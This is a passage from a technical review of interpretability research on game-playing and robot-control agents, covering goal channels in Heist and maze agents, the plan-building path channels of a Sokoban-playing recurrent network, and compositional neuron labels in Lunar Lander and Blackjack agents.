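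Two results suggest that the figures are rough. A probe on the whole of conv1a did no better than chance, even though it could have used the channels that identify keys well. Most likely, the probe failed to learn from so many inputs. A probe on fc3 was also at chance, even though fc3 produces the action probabilities and a probe there should be able to predict where the agent is about to go.

Even perfect probes couldn't show whether the targets share channels, because a probe on conv3a would be just as accurate if each object had its own channel as if the objects shared one channel with four levels. The table also covers only four of the five convolutional layers. If the layers are named as in the CoinRun network, the missing one is 2b, where Hilton and colleagues found most of their object detectors.

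### Searching for hidden specialists

A layer can appear to have shared channels because each channel mixes several specialised signals. For example, if a blue-key signal is spread over channels 3, 9 and 20, and a green-key signal over 9, 20 and 31, the layer has two specialised directions even though no single channel is specialised. A sparse autoencoder might separate the two signals.

The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as channels. For the 32 activations x at one position of the grid, such a network calculates

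f = max(0, Wx + b), x̂ = Df + d

where f holds the 128 features, x̂ is the reconstruction, and W, D, b and d are learned. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The reconstructions were very accurate. When the researchers substituted them for the real activations, the agent kept 99.6 per cent of its performance with conv4a and 102 per cent with conv3a.

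They then compared features with channels in a maze with each of the four objects at the end of a different arm. They set one channel or feature to a chosen value at a single location and recorded which object the agent pursued. Many features, like the original channels, led the agent to several objects depending on the value, whereas specialised features should each have led to only one. The researchers conclude that the sharing is real and not an effect of mixed signals.

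Most of the successful edits needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they have the same weakness as the +5.5 edit to the maze agent's channel 55. A feature that responds only to blue keys in normal play might lead the agent almost anywhere when set to ten times its usual strength. A better test of specialisation would be to record which objects activate each feature during play, and then silence that feature.

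The accurate reconstructions raise another problem. An autoencoder of this size can copy the layer by giving each channel two features, one for its positive values and one for its negative values:

x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

Copying the channels this way takes 64 of the 128 features and reconstructs all 32 channels perfectly. The features would then behave like the channels they copy, and all five autoencoders would agree. The penalty on activity discourages copying only if λ is large enough. The average number of features active at each position would show whether copying had happened. An average of up to 32 would be consistent with it, while two or three would mean that the autoencoder had found a more compact description.

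Each feature also reads only one position of the grid, so it can't detect a target encoded in the arrangement of activity across positions.

In other game-playing agents, there may not always be hidden features for an autoencoder to find. DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, trained autoencoders on a dense layer of 512 neurons in each of 24 Ms. Pac-Man agents. These autoencoders also had four features per neuron, but 70 to 85 per cent of the features never activated. The autoencoders for the best agents had about 400 to 550 live features, close to the number of neurons. DuPlessie suggests that the best agents may not pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, but also that the autoencoders may work poorly on them. In the agent studied in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), single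 channels were at least as easy to interpret as autoencoder features.

If small game-playing networks store few mixed signals, the failure to find specialised features in Heist adds little evidence beyond the channels themselves. The claim that several targets share channels then depends on how the channels respond to each object, which the parallel rollouts measure only indirectly.

### Does the maze agent really differ?

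The Heist researchers contrast their shared channels with the single-goal agent's dedicated cheese channels, and suggest that networks may represent one goal differently from several. They say that ablating individual cheese channels could retarget the agent. Mini and colleagues, however, retargeted it by raising activations, and silencing channel 55 only slightly reduced the agent's attraction to the cheese.

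The agents and the studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Maze agent | Heist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | cheese | three keys and a gem |
| Convolutional layers | 15 | 5 |
| Channels in the layers compared | 128 | 32 |
| Training levels | 100,000 | unlimited |
| Training steps | 200 million | about 800 million |
| Search for specialised channels | inspecting grids as the cheese moves | averaging grids as the object changes |

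The maze and Heist agents may not differ in this respect. Cheese was the maze agent's only target, so a channel for cheese can't be distinguished from a channel for whatever the agent should go to next. Channel 55 might have responded to keys as well if the maze had contained any. In both networks, activity at a location affects whether the agent goes there, so the cheese channels could be a single-target version of the Heist agent's shared channels. One test would be to train a network with the maze agent's design on cheese and one other target, then check whether both excite the same channels. Adding a key to the existing agent's mazes would be quicker, but the results would be harder to interpret because that agent has never encountered a key.

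If the difference is real, the number of goals is a natural explanation. All four Heist targets require the agent to find a route and follow it, so a network that marks the next destination in one set of channels can use the same route-finding weights for every target. The fixed order of the keys also helps, because the agent seldom has to compare targets. To test this, researchers could train the same network on versions of Heist with one, two and three keys, and then on a version where the key order varies.

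Network size could matter because 32 channels leave less room for separate detectors than 128. But a small network can still specialise when it has to deal with several objects. The CoinRun agent had the same five-layer design and developed separate detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. These objects require different responses, since the agent has to jump over a buzzsaw but can run into a coin. Specialisation may therefore depend on how many different responses the objects require. This explanation is tentative because the CoinRun detectors were in layer 2b, while the Heist results mostly concern other layers.

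The number of training levels seems a less promising explanation. The diversity hypothesis predicts that unlimited levels make interpretable object detectors more likely, but the Heist study reports the opposite. The Heist agent also trained for four times as many steps, however, and the two effects can't be separated without further runs. The researchers mention that the full-sized network can learn Heist from a limited set of levels, so further runs could train both sizes of network on both games, with the same levels and steps for each size, and repeat every combination several times.

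The method of analysis is the easiest explanation to check, because doing so requires no new training. Looking for bright patches, as Mini and colleagues did, favours local detectors, while averaging favours gradual changes across a grid. If the grid in conv4a were the same size as the CoinRun network's, it would have 64 positions, and a detector active at only one of them would change the average by a sixty-fourth of its activation. Using both methods on both agents would show how much of the contrast comes from the method. For Heist, this means moving each object around the maze and recording the response of every channel, including those in layer 2b, at the object's location.

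Ablation could then show what those channels do. A channel serves a shared function if silencing it across its whole grid makes the agent worse at reaching all four objects. If the agent misses only blue keys, the channel is specialised in the sense used here, even if the channel's activity also varies with other objects.

Researchers could extend the comparison to other agents with several targets. In a maze game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for the chests. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. If keys and chests have separate channels, researchers could suppress key collection alone, but if they share channels, suppressing the pursuit of one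 should impair the pursuit of the other.

Changing an agent's activations may not always redirect it. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a transformer, a network that processes a series of past observations, trained on the survival game Craftax. Attempts to change its target through goal representations found with probes had little success, while fine-tuning a small share of the weights helped to locate the parameters that determine which rewards it pursues. The network design and the game both differ from those in the Heist work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having several goals. The result fits the argument of Csordás and colleagues that functions can be separate in a network's weights even when they share its units.

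## Sokoban: an inventory of every channel in three recurrent layers

The maze and Heist studies concentrated on channels that stood out and left much of each layer unexamined. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and traced how the weights between the channels build a plan. (The version published at a 2026 conference is titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.) They labelled 75 of the channels, most of which represent moves the agent is going to make. Several channels often represent the same direction, but there is little evidence that the network could do without many of them.

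### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled board and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner makes the level unsolvable. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues list the rewards: 10 for solving the level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step.

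The training levels have four boxes on a 10 by 10 board, and the network sees each square as one coloured pixel. It trained on 900,000 levels for 2 billion steps. It solves 99.3 per cent of new ordinary levels, 76.6 per cent of a medium-difficulty set and 42.8 per cent of a hard set.

Unlike the CoinRun and maze agents, this network has a memory. An encoder passes the image to three recurrent layers of 32 channels each, and each channel's grid is the same size as the board. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. At each tick, a layer receives the encoded image, its own output from the previous tick and the output of the layer before it. The first layer has no layer before it, so it receives the last layer's output from the previous tick instead. After the third tick, a dense layer turns the last layer's output into an action.

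Within a layer, four intermediate grids called gates determine each channel's output h:

c = f × c_old + i × j

h = o × tanh(c)

Here c is the channel's stored memory, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The gates i and o also lie between −1 and 1, while f and j lie between 0 and 1 and control how much information passes through. When j is near 0, hardly any of the new information in i enters the memory. Because h can be negative, some channels signal a planned move with a negative value. From here on, "active" means far from zero in whichever direction the channel uses.

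The study numbers the layers 0, 1 and 2, and writes L1H17 for channel 17 of layer 1.

### What the 96 channels carry

Taufeeque and colleagues watched each channel during play, guessed its role and tested the guesses on other levels or by intervening. A box-down channel, for instance, is active on every square from which the agent will later push a box down. A row of active squares in such a channel is a stretch of planned path. Sorting the full list in the study's appendix by layer gives these totals:

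| What the channel carries | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future box pushes in one direction | 9 | 7 | 4 | 20 |
| Future agent steps in one direction | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| The agent's next action | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Objects, mainly targets | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Moves in several directions combined | 8 | 8 | 13 | 29 |
| No label | 11 | 8 | 2 | 21 |

The 59 channels that carry box moves, agent moves or combinations of moves are called path channels. Box-move channels are most common in layer 0, and all the next-action channels are in layer 2, from which the network reads its action. The number of unlabelled channels falls from 11 in layer 0 to 2 in layer 2. Channels near the output may be easier to label, because an observer can compare them with the agent's actions.

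The channels in layer 2 have varied functions. One is for pushing boxes up, one for pushing them left and two for pushing them right. For each of the four directions, one next-action channel is active on the agent's own square and another spreads that signal over the whole board. L2H7 is positive on unsolved boxes and targets and negative on targets that already have a box, so it encodes two features, one with each sign. Some channels combine directions, such as L2H0, which responds to box pushes in any direction, and L2H22, which responds to pushes right or down.

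The table's labels are less exact than they look. L2H17 is in the combined group, but *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the team's earlier study of the same network, found that it detects targets almost perfectly. Its F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most targets and raises few false alarms, was 97.8 per cent. The later study's notes describe the channel as strongly positive on targets but also weakly negative on the future positions of boxes.

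A statistical check supports the claim that these channels carry plans. The team predicted each channel's activations from 5 features of the current board and 12 features of future moves. For the box channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activations, compared with 0.21 using only the current board features. For the unlabelled channels, the correlation was 0.40 with the future-move features and 0.16 without them. Many of the unlabelled channels therefore probably also carry some information about the plan, in a form nobody has identified.

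### Six channels for "down"

Six channels carry pushes down, six carry pushes right, five left and three up. Part of the repetition comes from having three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a separate plan in each layer lets the network search further ahead. Filter width helps explain this, because a filter three positions wide can move information by only one square each time the network applies it. If only one layer had a channel for pushes right, a path to the right could grow by one square per tick, or three per move. With such a channel in all three layers, it can grow by up to nine squares per move.

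The remaining repetition is within layers. Layer 0 has three channels for pushes down, and layer 1 has another three. Most of this repetition disappears when the channels are divided by how far ahead they predict. Short-term channels are best at predicting roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels are best at predicting later ones, up to about 50 moves ahead. The measure is the AUC, the probability that a channel is more active on a square where the predicted push will happen than on one where it won't. Each kind of channel reaches an AUC of about 95 per cent or more over the moves it predicts best.

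The division between short-term and long-term channels matters when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose box A will cross it to the right on this move, and box B will cross it downwards twenty moves later. Short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a short-term "down" on that square would interfere with the "right" that the agent needs now. The network stores the later move in the long-term channel L0H14. L1H17, a short-term channel for pushes down, has low activation on that square because L0H9, a short-term channel for pushes right, holds L1H17's j gate near zero. When box A has left the square, L0H9 is no longer active there, so the gate opens and L0H14's signal passes into L1H17.

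Taufeeque and colleagues saw this sequence in averages over many squares where a push right preceded a push down. The long-term and short-term channels for one direction differ exactly when the plan needs both, so they are not duplicates, but they overlap at other times. For example, L0H24, the long-term channel for pushes up, stays active even after the short-term channels have taken over the move.

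Among the 20 box channels, four pairs have the same layer, direction and time horizon. The last column gives the correlations from the statistical check described above.

| Pair | Both carry | Correlation with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| L0H9 and L0H17 | short-term pushes right | 0.71 and 0.77 |
| L0H14 and L0H20 | long-term pushes down | 0.72 and 0.65 |
| L1H11 and L1H27 | short-term pushes left | 0.62 and 0.86 |
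| L1H17 and L1H19 | short-term pushes down | 0.74 and 0.44 |

If one channel were an exact copy of its partner, the same 17 features would predict both equally well. The method allows for copies that have the opposite sign or are shifted by a square, as many channels in this network are relative to the board. The two pairs in layer 1 are clearly not copies. Those in layer 0 are closer and could share most of their information. In its notes, the team tentatively calls L1H19 a "follower", which might mean that it repeats a plan formed elsewhere.

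At most four of the 20 box channels are plain duplicates of another channel in their layer. The 29 combined channels are a larger source of possible redundancy, because a channel that sums rightward and downward pushes may contain nothing that the single-direction channels lack. Such a channel could still be useful, since later layers then don't need to do the addition.

### Erasing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues tested which channels hold information from one move to the next by replacing the activations of a group of channels with those the network produces when it starts with an empty memory and receives only the previous observation. This preserves whatever the network can compute in a single move and removes everything the channels held from earlier moves. They then measured how much the solve rate fell on medium-difficulty levels.

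| Channels changed | Number | Fall in solve rate | Fall per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% | 0.98 |
| Path channels chosen at random | 37 | 41.3% | 1.12 |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% | 0.28 |

Erasing the memory of path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the memory of the same number of other channels. This supports the labels, because if they are right, the path channels should hold the plan.

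The figures also allow a rough test for backups. If harm were proportional to the number of channels changed, changing 37 of the 59 would cause 37/59 of the full harm, a fall of 36.1 per cent. Widespread backup would make the harm smaller, because the 22 unchanged channels would compensate for many of the changed ones. For instance, if every path channel had one perfect backup and harm occurred only when both were changed, the expected fall would be about 22 per cent, because a random choice of 37 channels includes both members of a given pair with a probability of (37/59) × (36/58) = 0.39. The actual fall was 41.3 per cent, slightly more than proportional.

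A simple model in which no channel backs up another fits well. In this model, each lost channel reduces the remaining solve rate by the same proportion. Losing all 59 channels leaves 42.4 per cent of the original solve rate, so losing 37 should leave 0.424^(37/59) = 0.584 of it, a fall of 41.6 per cent. The team measured almost exactly that.

The test could miss a few pairs of channels that back each other up, because a few pairs among 59 channels would hardly change the total. The study also gives a margin of two to three points for each figure without defining it. With only two group sizes, the test can't show how the damage changes with each additional channel lost. The loss of any five channels might be harmless, with the damage starting only after that.

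The experiment also measures memory, so the 10.5 per cent doesn't mean that the network can do without the other 37 channels. These include the eight next-action channels, which control the agent almost completely but can be recalculated at every move, and L1H10, which mainly marks targets and boxes. According to the team's notes, ablating L1H10 alone changed 18 of 20 levels, so nothing else in the network seems to replace it fully.

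After the memory of every path channel was erased, the network still solved more than 40% as many levels as before, presumably because it can rebuild part of the plan from the board at each move, which serves as a kind of backup. Removing the channels' activations entirely would prevent this and could do much more damage.

### Editing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next move by editing channels according to their labels. They did this at 10,000 moments of play and counted an edit as successful if it produced any of the alternative moves they aimed for. For comparison, they made edits using linear probes from the earlier study. Each probe reads 192 numbers at a square (the memories c and h of all 96 channels), and they edited these numbers along the direction the probe had learned.

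| What the team edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Agent channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box moves | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent moves | 20.7% |

The agent channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team did not exclude moments when it was. For box moves, the difference between the channels and the probe is within the margins of error. The probe figures are best cases, which count a success if any of the three other directions works without getting a box stuck. The probes' average success rates were 49.3 per cent for boxes and 7.1 per cent for the agent. The best cases are the fairer comparison because the channel test also accepts any alternative move.

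In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the best single channel predicted the next action about as well as a probe on all the hidden-state channels, and better than a sparse autoencoder feature. For "right", the F1 scores were 91.7 per cent for the channel, 92.2 for the probe and 85.8 for the feature. For "left", they were 85.1, 85.0 and 76.2. A probe can combine any number of channels, so it should have done much better than the single channel if each channel held only a little of the information. The single channel is therefore a natural unit of analysis in this network, at least for the next action.

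The edits changed many channels together, so they don't show how much each one contributes, but there is better evidence on whether the layers are redundant. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same basic design and found that they could decode the plan with probes about equally well from each of its three layers. They then built 200 levels where the agent had a short and a long route, and another 200 where a box did. In both sets, they edited one layer at a time to make the agent prefer the long route.

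Edits to the agent's path succeeded in 94.6, 90.1 and 98.8 per cent of cases in the first, second and third layers. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56.2, 72.7 and 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size mostly had success rates of about 30 per cent, though the rates varied widely. Editing the plan in one layer was usually enough to take the agent off the short route, even though the other two layers were unedited. The layers' copies of the plan are therefore not independent and make poor backups, probably because each layer passes its plan to the others at every tick, so an error in one copy can spread to the rest.

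### Following one plan through the weights

The study explains how the path channels become active. In the simplest example, a box on an open level has to move both down and right to reach its target, and going down first is as good as going right first.

Because the encoder has no step that removes negative values, its weights can be multiplied with those of a gate to give a single filter, nine squares wide, from the pixels to the gate. These combined filters show that a box activates the box-down channels on squares below it, and a target activates them on squares above it. The plan therefore starts at both ends, with pieces of path appearing next to the box and next to the target on the first move.

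Recurrent weights then lengthen the pieces of path. In a box-right channel, a planned push on one square activates the next square to the right, which extends the path forward from the box. Other weights activate the square to the left, which extends it backward from the target. The weights that connect channels for different directions produce turns. They are weaker, so a path normally turns only where it can't continue straight. In the output of their probes, Bush and colleagues had seen plans grow from boxes and from targets, and these weights provide a mechanism for that growth.

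This account describes averages over many channels. The appendix also shows the individual filters that link one box-down channel to another, and most of them lack the tidy pattern, so a reader who picked one at random would probably not recognise it as part of a path-extending mechanism. The average may still be what matters, because a channel sums the signals from all its inputs.

When the weights extend a path past a target or into an obstacle, the encoder and the object channels cancel the extension by sending a negative signal to the new square. The object channels therefore affect the plan even though they contain no moves.

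In the example level, both routes soon appear in the channels, and "down" and "right" are about equally active on the box's square. The short-term channels for different directions have negative weights between them, and each also strengthens itself, so a small lead grows. Suppose the two activations start at 0.52 and 0.48, and at each tick the leading channel gains half the gap between them while the other loses half. The gap then doubles at each tick, and the activations become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, 0.66 and 0.34, and 0.82 and 0.18. In the real network, "down" has a slightly stronger connection to itself and wins by the end of the second move. When the team set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

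The earlier study of this network found no evidence that it represents several plans at once. One likely reason is that its probes assigned only one direction to each square, so they could not show a second direction that the network represented almost as strongly. Inspecting the channels separately revealed both directions.

The network then converts the winning plan into an action. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, so the agent-down channel L1H18 copies the box-down channel L1H17 one square higher. Agent channels also extend their own paths, which connect the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move planned for the agent's current square and spread it over the board, and the dense layer takes the result as input. After the move, the new positions of the agent and the box produce signals that erase the finished step from the plan.

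The weights that normally extend a path also let the network abandon a bad one. In one 20 by 20 level, a path growing backward from the target goes straight on at a junction, turns right at a wall and then runs into another wall. The activations at the last square become strongly negative. The weights carry this negative signal back along the path, weakening it until a different branch at the junction can grow. When the team forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through it.

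### Channels that need each other

Unlike units in an ordinary layer, these channels connect directly to each other, because each layer receives its own previous output. This complicates both the labels and the ablations. The label "box-down" accurately describes what L1H17 carries, but the channel can't produce a sensible path without object channels to stop it and channels for other directions to supply its turns. Because channels with specialised functions depend on each other in this way, a search for groups with few connections between them, the approach behind the modules discussed in a later section, might well put most of the path channels together.

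Competition also makes ablations harder to interpret. The box-down and box-right channels represent different moves, and the example level can be solved with either. If an experimenter silenced "down" on the box's square, "right" would win and the box would still reach the target, but by a different route. Someone who checked only the solve rate would miss this change and might conclude that the box-down signal was unnecessary there, or that the box-right channel was a copy of it.

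The competitive weights appeared early in training. The study tracks them with the measure

(s − x) / (|s| + |x|)

where s is the average weight from channels for one direction to channels for the same direction, and x is the average weight between different directions. The measure jumped from −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of 2 billion steps. The jump looks more dramatic than it is, because the formula gives exactly +1 whenever s is positive and x is negative, however small they are. The weights themselves kept growing for the rest of training.

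### Five networks, trained separately

An inventory of one network might reflect only its particular starting weights, so Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks with the same design and different random seeds. They labelled the channels in these networks with a program instead of by hand. It labelled a channel as a box or agent channel if its AUC for predicting such moves exceeded 95 per cent.

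| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 |
| Second | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| Third | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 |

All five networks have short-term and long-term channels, as well as weights that extend paths forward and backward. Most also show clear competition between directions. The general scheme is therefore not specific to one training run.

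The counts are less reliable. The program found 31 box channels in the main network, where hand labelling had found 20, probably because some combined channels also predict box moves well enough to be counted. The counts are more useful for comparing networks. By the program's count, the second network has ten fewer box channels than the main one and still plans in the same way, which suggests that the main network could have learned to manage with fewer. Removing ten from the main network now might still harm it, because its other weights developed around them. Comparing the five networks' solve rates would show whether the extra channels help.

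### Longer paths and unexplained behaviour

If the account of path extension is right, strengthening the relevant weights should help the network plan routes that are currently too long for it. The original network solves zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares and fails on larger ones, however much extra time it gets. Its plans fade after 10 to 15 squares. Suppose each square passes on 80 per cent of its activation to the next. After ten squares, 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, is left. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 per cent, and 66 per cent of the signal then remains after ten squares.

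Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the network's recurrent weights by 1.2, after which it solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. A similar change let it solve a 40 by 40 version of the level with the dead end. The dense layer accepts only 10 by 10 boards, so for these tests the team replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action from the last recurrent layer. The probe agrees with the dense layer on only 77.9 per cent of moves in medium-difficulty levels, but was good enough for long routes. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism, because the team changed particular weights and got the improvement that their explanation predicts.

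Much of the network's behaviour is still unexplained, and the 21 unlabelled channels account for a large part of this. The researchers describe these channels as "not very useful" in one table, but report in the main text that their activations are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. The researchers also do not know why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets up to 10 or 15 squares away, when the extension weights alone would extend them in every possible direction.

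The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save steps. The researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent keeps pushing a box onto a target, taking it off and putting a different box there. The network plans for each box separately, which may be why two boxes can end up with the same target. Nobody has traced that failure to particular channels.

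## Lunar Lander, Blackjack and robot manipulation: describing single neurons in dense layers

Taufeeque and colleagues could match the Sokoban channels to squares of the board, but a neuron in a dense layer outputs only one number per observation. Many control agents also receive a short list of measurements, such as height and speed, instead of an image, so researchers can't interpret their neurons by collecting image patches or optimising images. Researchers have instead described these neurons by the states in which they are active, how well the agent does when they are active, or what the agent can't do without them.

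### Labels built from ranges

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, labelled neurons in two small DQN agents. One plays Blackjack, and the other plays Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The Lunar Lander agent receives eight numbers: the spacecraft's horizontal and vertical position, its speed in each direction, its angle, its rotation speed, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. Each network has three dense layers of 64 neurons. The labelled neurons are in the penultimate layer, whose outputs are used to estimate the value of each action.

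The method adapts a technique that Mu and Andreas introduced in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) for image and language networks. Image collections come with ready-made concepts such as "dog", but a list of speeds and positions doesn't. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each continuous measurement into ranges, with boundaries where the agent's value estimate V changes most. They scored a possible boundary by how much it reduces the variance of V:

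reduction = Var(V) − (n_L/n) × Var(V_L) − (n_R/n) × Var(V_R)

Here n is the number of states, and L and R are the states on either side of the boundary. Suppose four states, in order of height, have value estimates of 10, 10, 2 and 2. The variance of these estimates is 16. A boundary in the middle leaves no variance on either side, so the reduction is 16, while a boundary after the lowest state reduces the variance by only 5.3. Four ranges per measurement were a good compromise between detail and simplicity. With the two leg contacts, this gives 26 basic concepts.

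A search then combines these concepts with AND, OR and NOT to find the formula that best matches a neuron's activity. The neuron counts as active in a state if its activation is above zero. The matching score, called the Jaccard similarity, is

J = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

where A is the set of states in which the neuron is active and C is the set in which the formula is true. Suppose a neuron is active in 80 of 1,000 states, and both legs are on the ground in all 80. If the left leg is down in 100 states, the label "left leg down" scores 80/100 = 0.80. If both legs are down in 82 states, "left leg down AND right leg down" scores 80/82 = 0.98. The search keeps the ten best formulas, extends each with another concept, and repeats this up to a maximum length of five.

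### What the labels say

The table puts some of the published formulas into words, using the study's own thresholds.

| Neuron | Active when | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander 19 | both legs are on the ground | 0.984 |
| Lunar Lander 41 | the right leg is off the ground AND (rotation is zero or negative OR sideways speed is between −0.34 and 0.48); OR sideways speed is above 0.48; OR height is above 1.37 | 0.999 |
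| Lunar Lander 9 | (the left leg is down OR the craft is left of −0.02) AND height is not above 1.37 | 0.840 |
| Blackjack 28 | the player's hand totals 17 to 21 | 0.92 |
| Blackjack 13 | the player's hand totals 6 to 10 | 0.79 |
| Blackjack 17 | the dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 |

Neuron 19 is a convincing detector of a completed landing. Its label is short, and its activation is about 7.9 when both legs are on the ground and drops to zero when the lander lifts off.

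Neuron 41 has the highest score, and its formula is true in almost every state where the right leg is off the ground. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as detecting a "high-energy" state, meaning high altitude or high speed. This is the least convincing interpretation, because the formula's range of sideways speeds, −0.34 to 0.48, includes zero. The formula is therefore also true when the craft hovers just above the pad, and it is false for some fast movements to the left.

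A label can score highly just because its neuron is nearly always active. If a neuron is active in 95 per cent of states, a formula that is always true scores 0.95. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, mention that the labels of unspecialised units tend towards a default rule. Neuron 41 may be such a case, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it was active. Reporting the always-true formula's score next to each label would solve this problem.

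Neuron 9 supposedly monitors the lower left of the screen. The study's text starts the top altitude range at 0.91, which would make this plausible, but its table of thresholds starts it at 1.37, on a scale that ends at 1.5. The condition "not above 1.37" excludes very little of that scale, so "left of the pad" describes the neuron almost as well.

The search can also miss the best formula, because it discards all but ten candidates at each step. La Rosa and Gilpin developed an exact search and applied it to three image classifiers. Where concepts overlapped, it found a different formula for 9, 23 and 39 per cent of the neurons. The scores improved only slightly, but some of the meanings changed. They also found labels with parts that no image tested, such as an exception for ball pits in dining rooms. Neuron 9's label probably has the same flaw, since a craft with a leg on the ground is never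 at a height of 1.37. With only 26 concepts, an exact search should be practical for Lunar Lander.

The choice of network also favoured clear labels. Jiang and colleagues tried several sizes, all of which solved the task, but the labels' average score fell steadily as the layers got wider. They chose 64 neurons per layer partly for this reason. They think wider networks spread the same knowledge over more neurons. If so, the labels would be less informative for most agents, which have much wider layers.

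### Changing the state instead of the neuron

To test whether the labels explain behaviour, Jiang and colleagues changed a state so that a neuron's label no longer applied. Neuron 5 contributes most to firing the left engine, and its label is mainly "to the right of the pad". With the craft at a horizontal position of 0.27, the neuron's value was 4.00 and the agent fired the left engine. When they moved the craft to −0.24, the value fell to −4.48, which counts as inactive, and the agent fired the main engine. In Blackjack, changing a hand from 6 to 17 deactivated neuron 13, and the agent stuck instead of taking another card. Similar changes deactivated neurons 28 and 17 and reversed the agent's choice.

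The study presents this as causal evidence, but the result shows only that the neuron and the action both depend on the state. Moving the craft changes the activation of every neuron that responds to position. Unless the craft was very high, the move also made neuron 9's label true, so neuron 9 may have caused the switch. Any competent Blackjack player takes a card on 6 and sticks on 17, whichever neurons encode the total. A better test would set neuron 5 to zero while the craft stays at 0.27, or hold neuron 5 at 4.00 while the craft moves. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against relying on such labels as proof of causation.

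The outgoing weights are better evidence of a causal role. Neuron 13, the weak-hand neuron, has a weight of −0.81 on the estimate for sticking and −0.35 on the estimate for taking a card. On a hand of 6, its activation is 2.04, so it lowers the first estimate by 1.65 and the second by 0.71, a net shift of 0.94 towards taking a card. The neuron therefore contributes directly to the decision, but the other 63 neurons might produce the same decision without it.

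Weights don't help, though, if the interpretation of the neuron is poor. Blackjack neuron 60 lowers both estimates. Its label, which scores only 0.60, involves a total of 20 or 21 against a dealer's 10. Jiang and colleagues say the neuron lowers the estimates in "almost-lost situations", but a player with 20 or 21 seldom loses, so either the label or the explanation is wrong.

### One broad concept or two purposes?

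A label may contain an OR only because the vocabulary is limited. Each Blackjack total is a separate concept, so a good hand has to be labelled "17 OR 18 OR 19 OR 20 OR 21". Mu and Andreas found the same in an image classifier, where one neuron's label was "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the vocabulary had no word for that. They inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated ones.

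Their judgement depended on what people find related, but a more useful criterion for an agent is whether two features require the same change in its action estimates. A dense neuron in the last hidden layer has one weight per action, so an activation of a given size has the same effect on the estimates whatever caused it. (The CoinRun coin channel, by contrast, encoded coins and speed at different positions.) If height and sideways speed require the same change, an OR neuron can treat them as one condition. If they require different changes, other neurons have to correct for the difference, and it makes more sense to say the neuron serves two purposes.

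Researchers could check this by silencing the neuron separately in states that satisfy each part of its label. They could also look at how strongly it activates, which the on-off score ignores. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) matches formulas to separate ranges of activation. For neuron 41, weak activity might match "in the air" while strong activity matches something more specific.

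### Neurons that predict success

An agent that learns to open a drawer and then trains on closing it usually forgets how to open it. In *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to prevent this by finding the neurons that hold the old skill and protecting them during the new training.

Most of their experiments use Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The agent has a policy network and a separate network that estimates returns, each with three hidden layers of 768 neurons. For each neuron, the team calculated its average activation and the agent's average performance, which on Meta-World is usually a matter of success or failure. They then counted how often the two went together:

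Acc = share of steps on which activation and performance are both above average or both not above average

Score = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

If a neuron and the agent's performance agree in this way on 850 of 1,000 steps, the neuron scores 0.85. If they agree on only 150 steps, it also scores 0.85, because its inactivity predicts success equally well.

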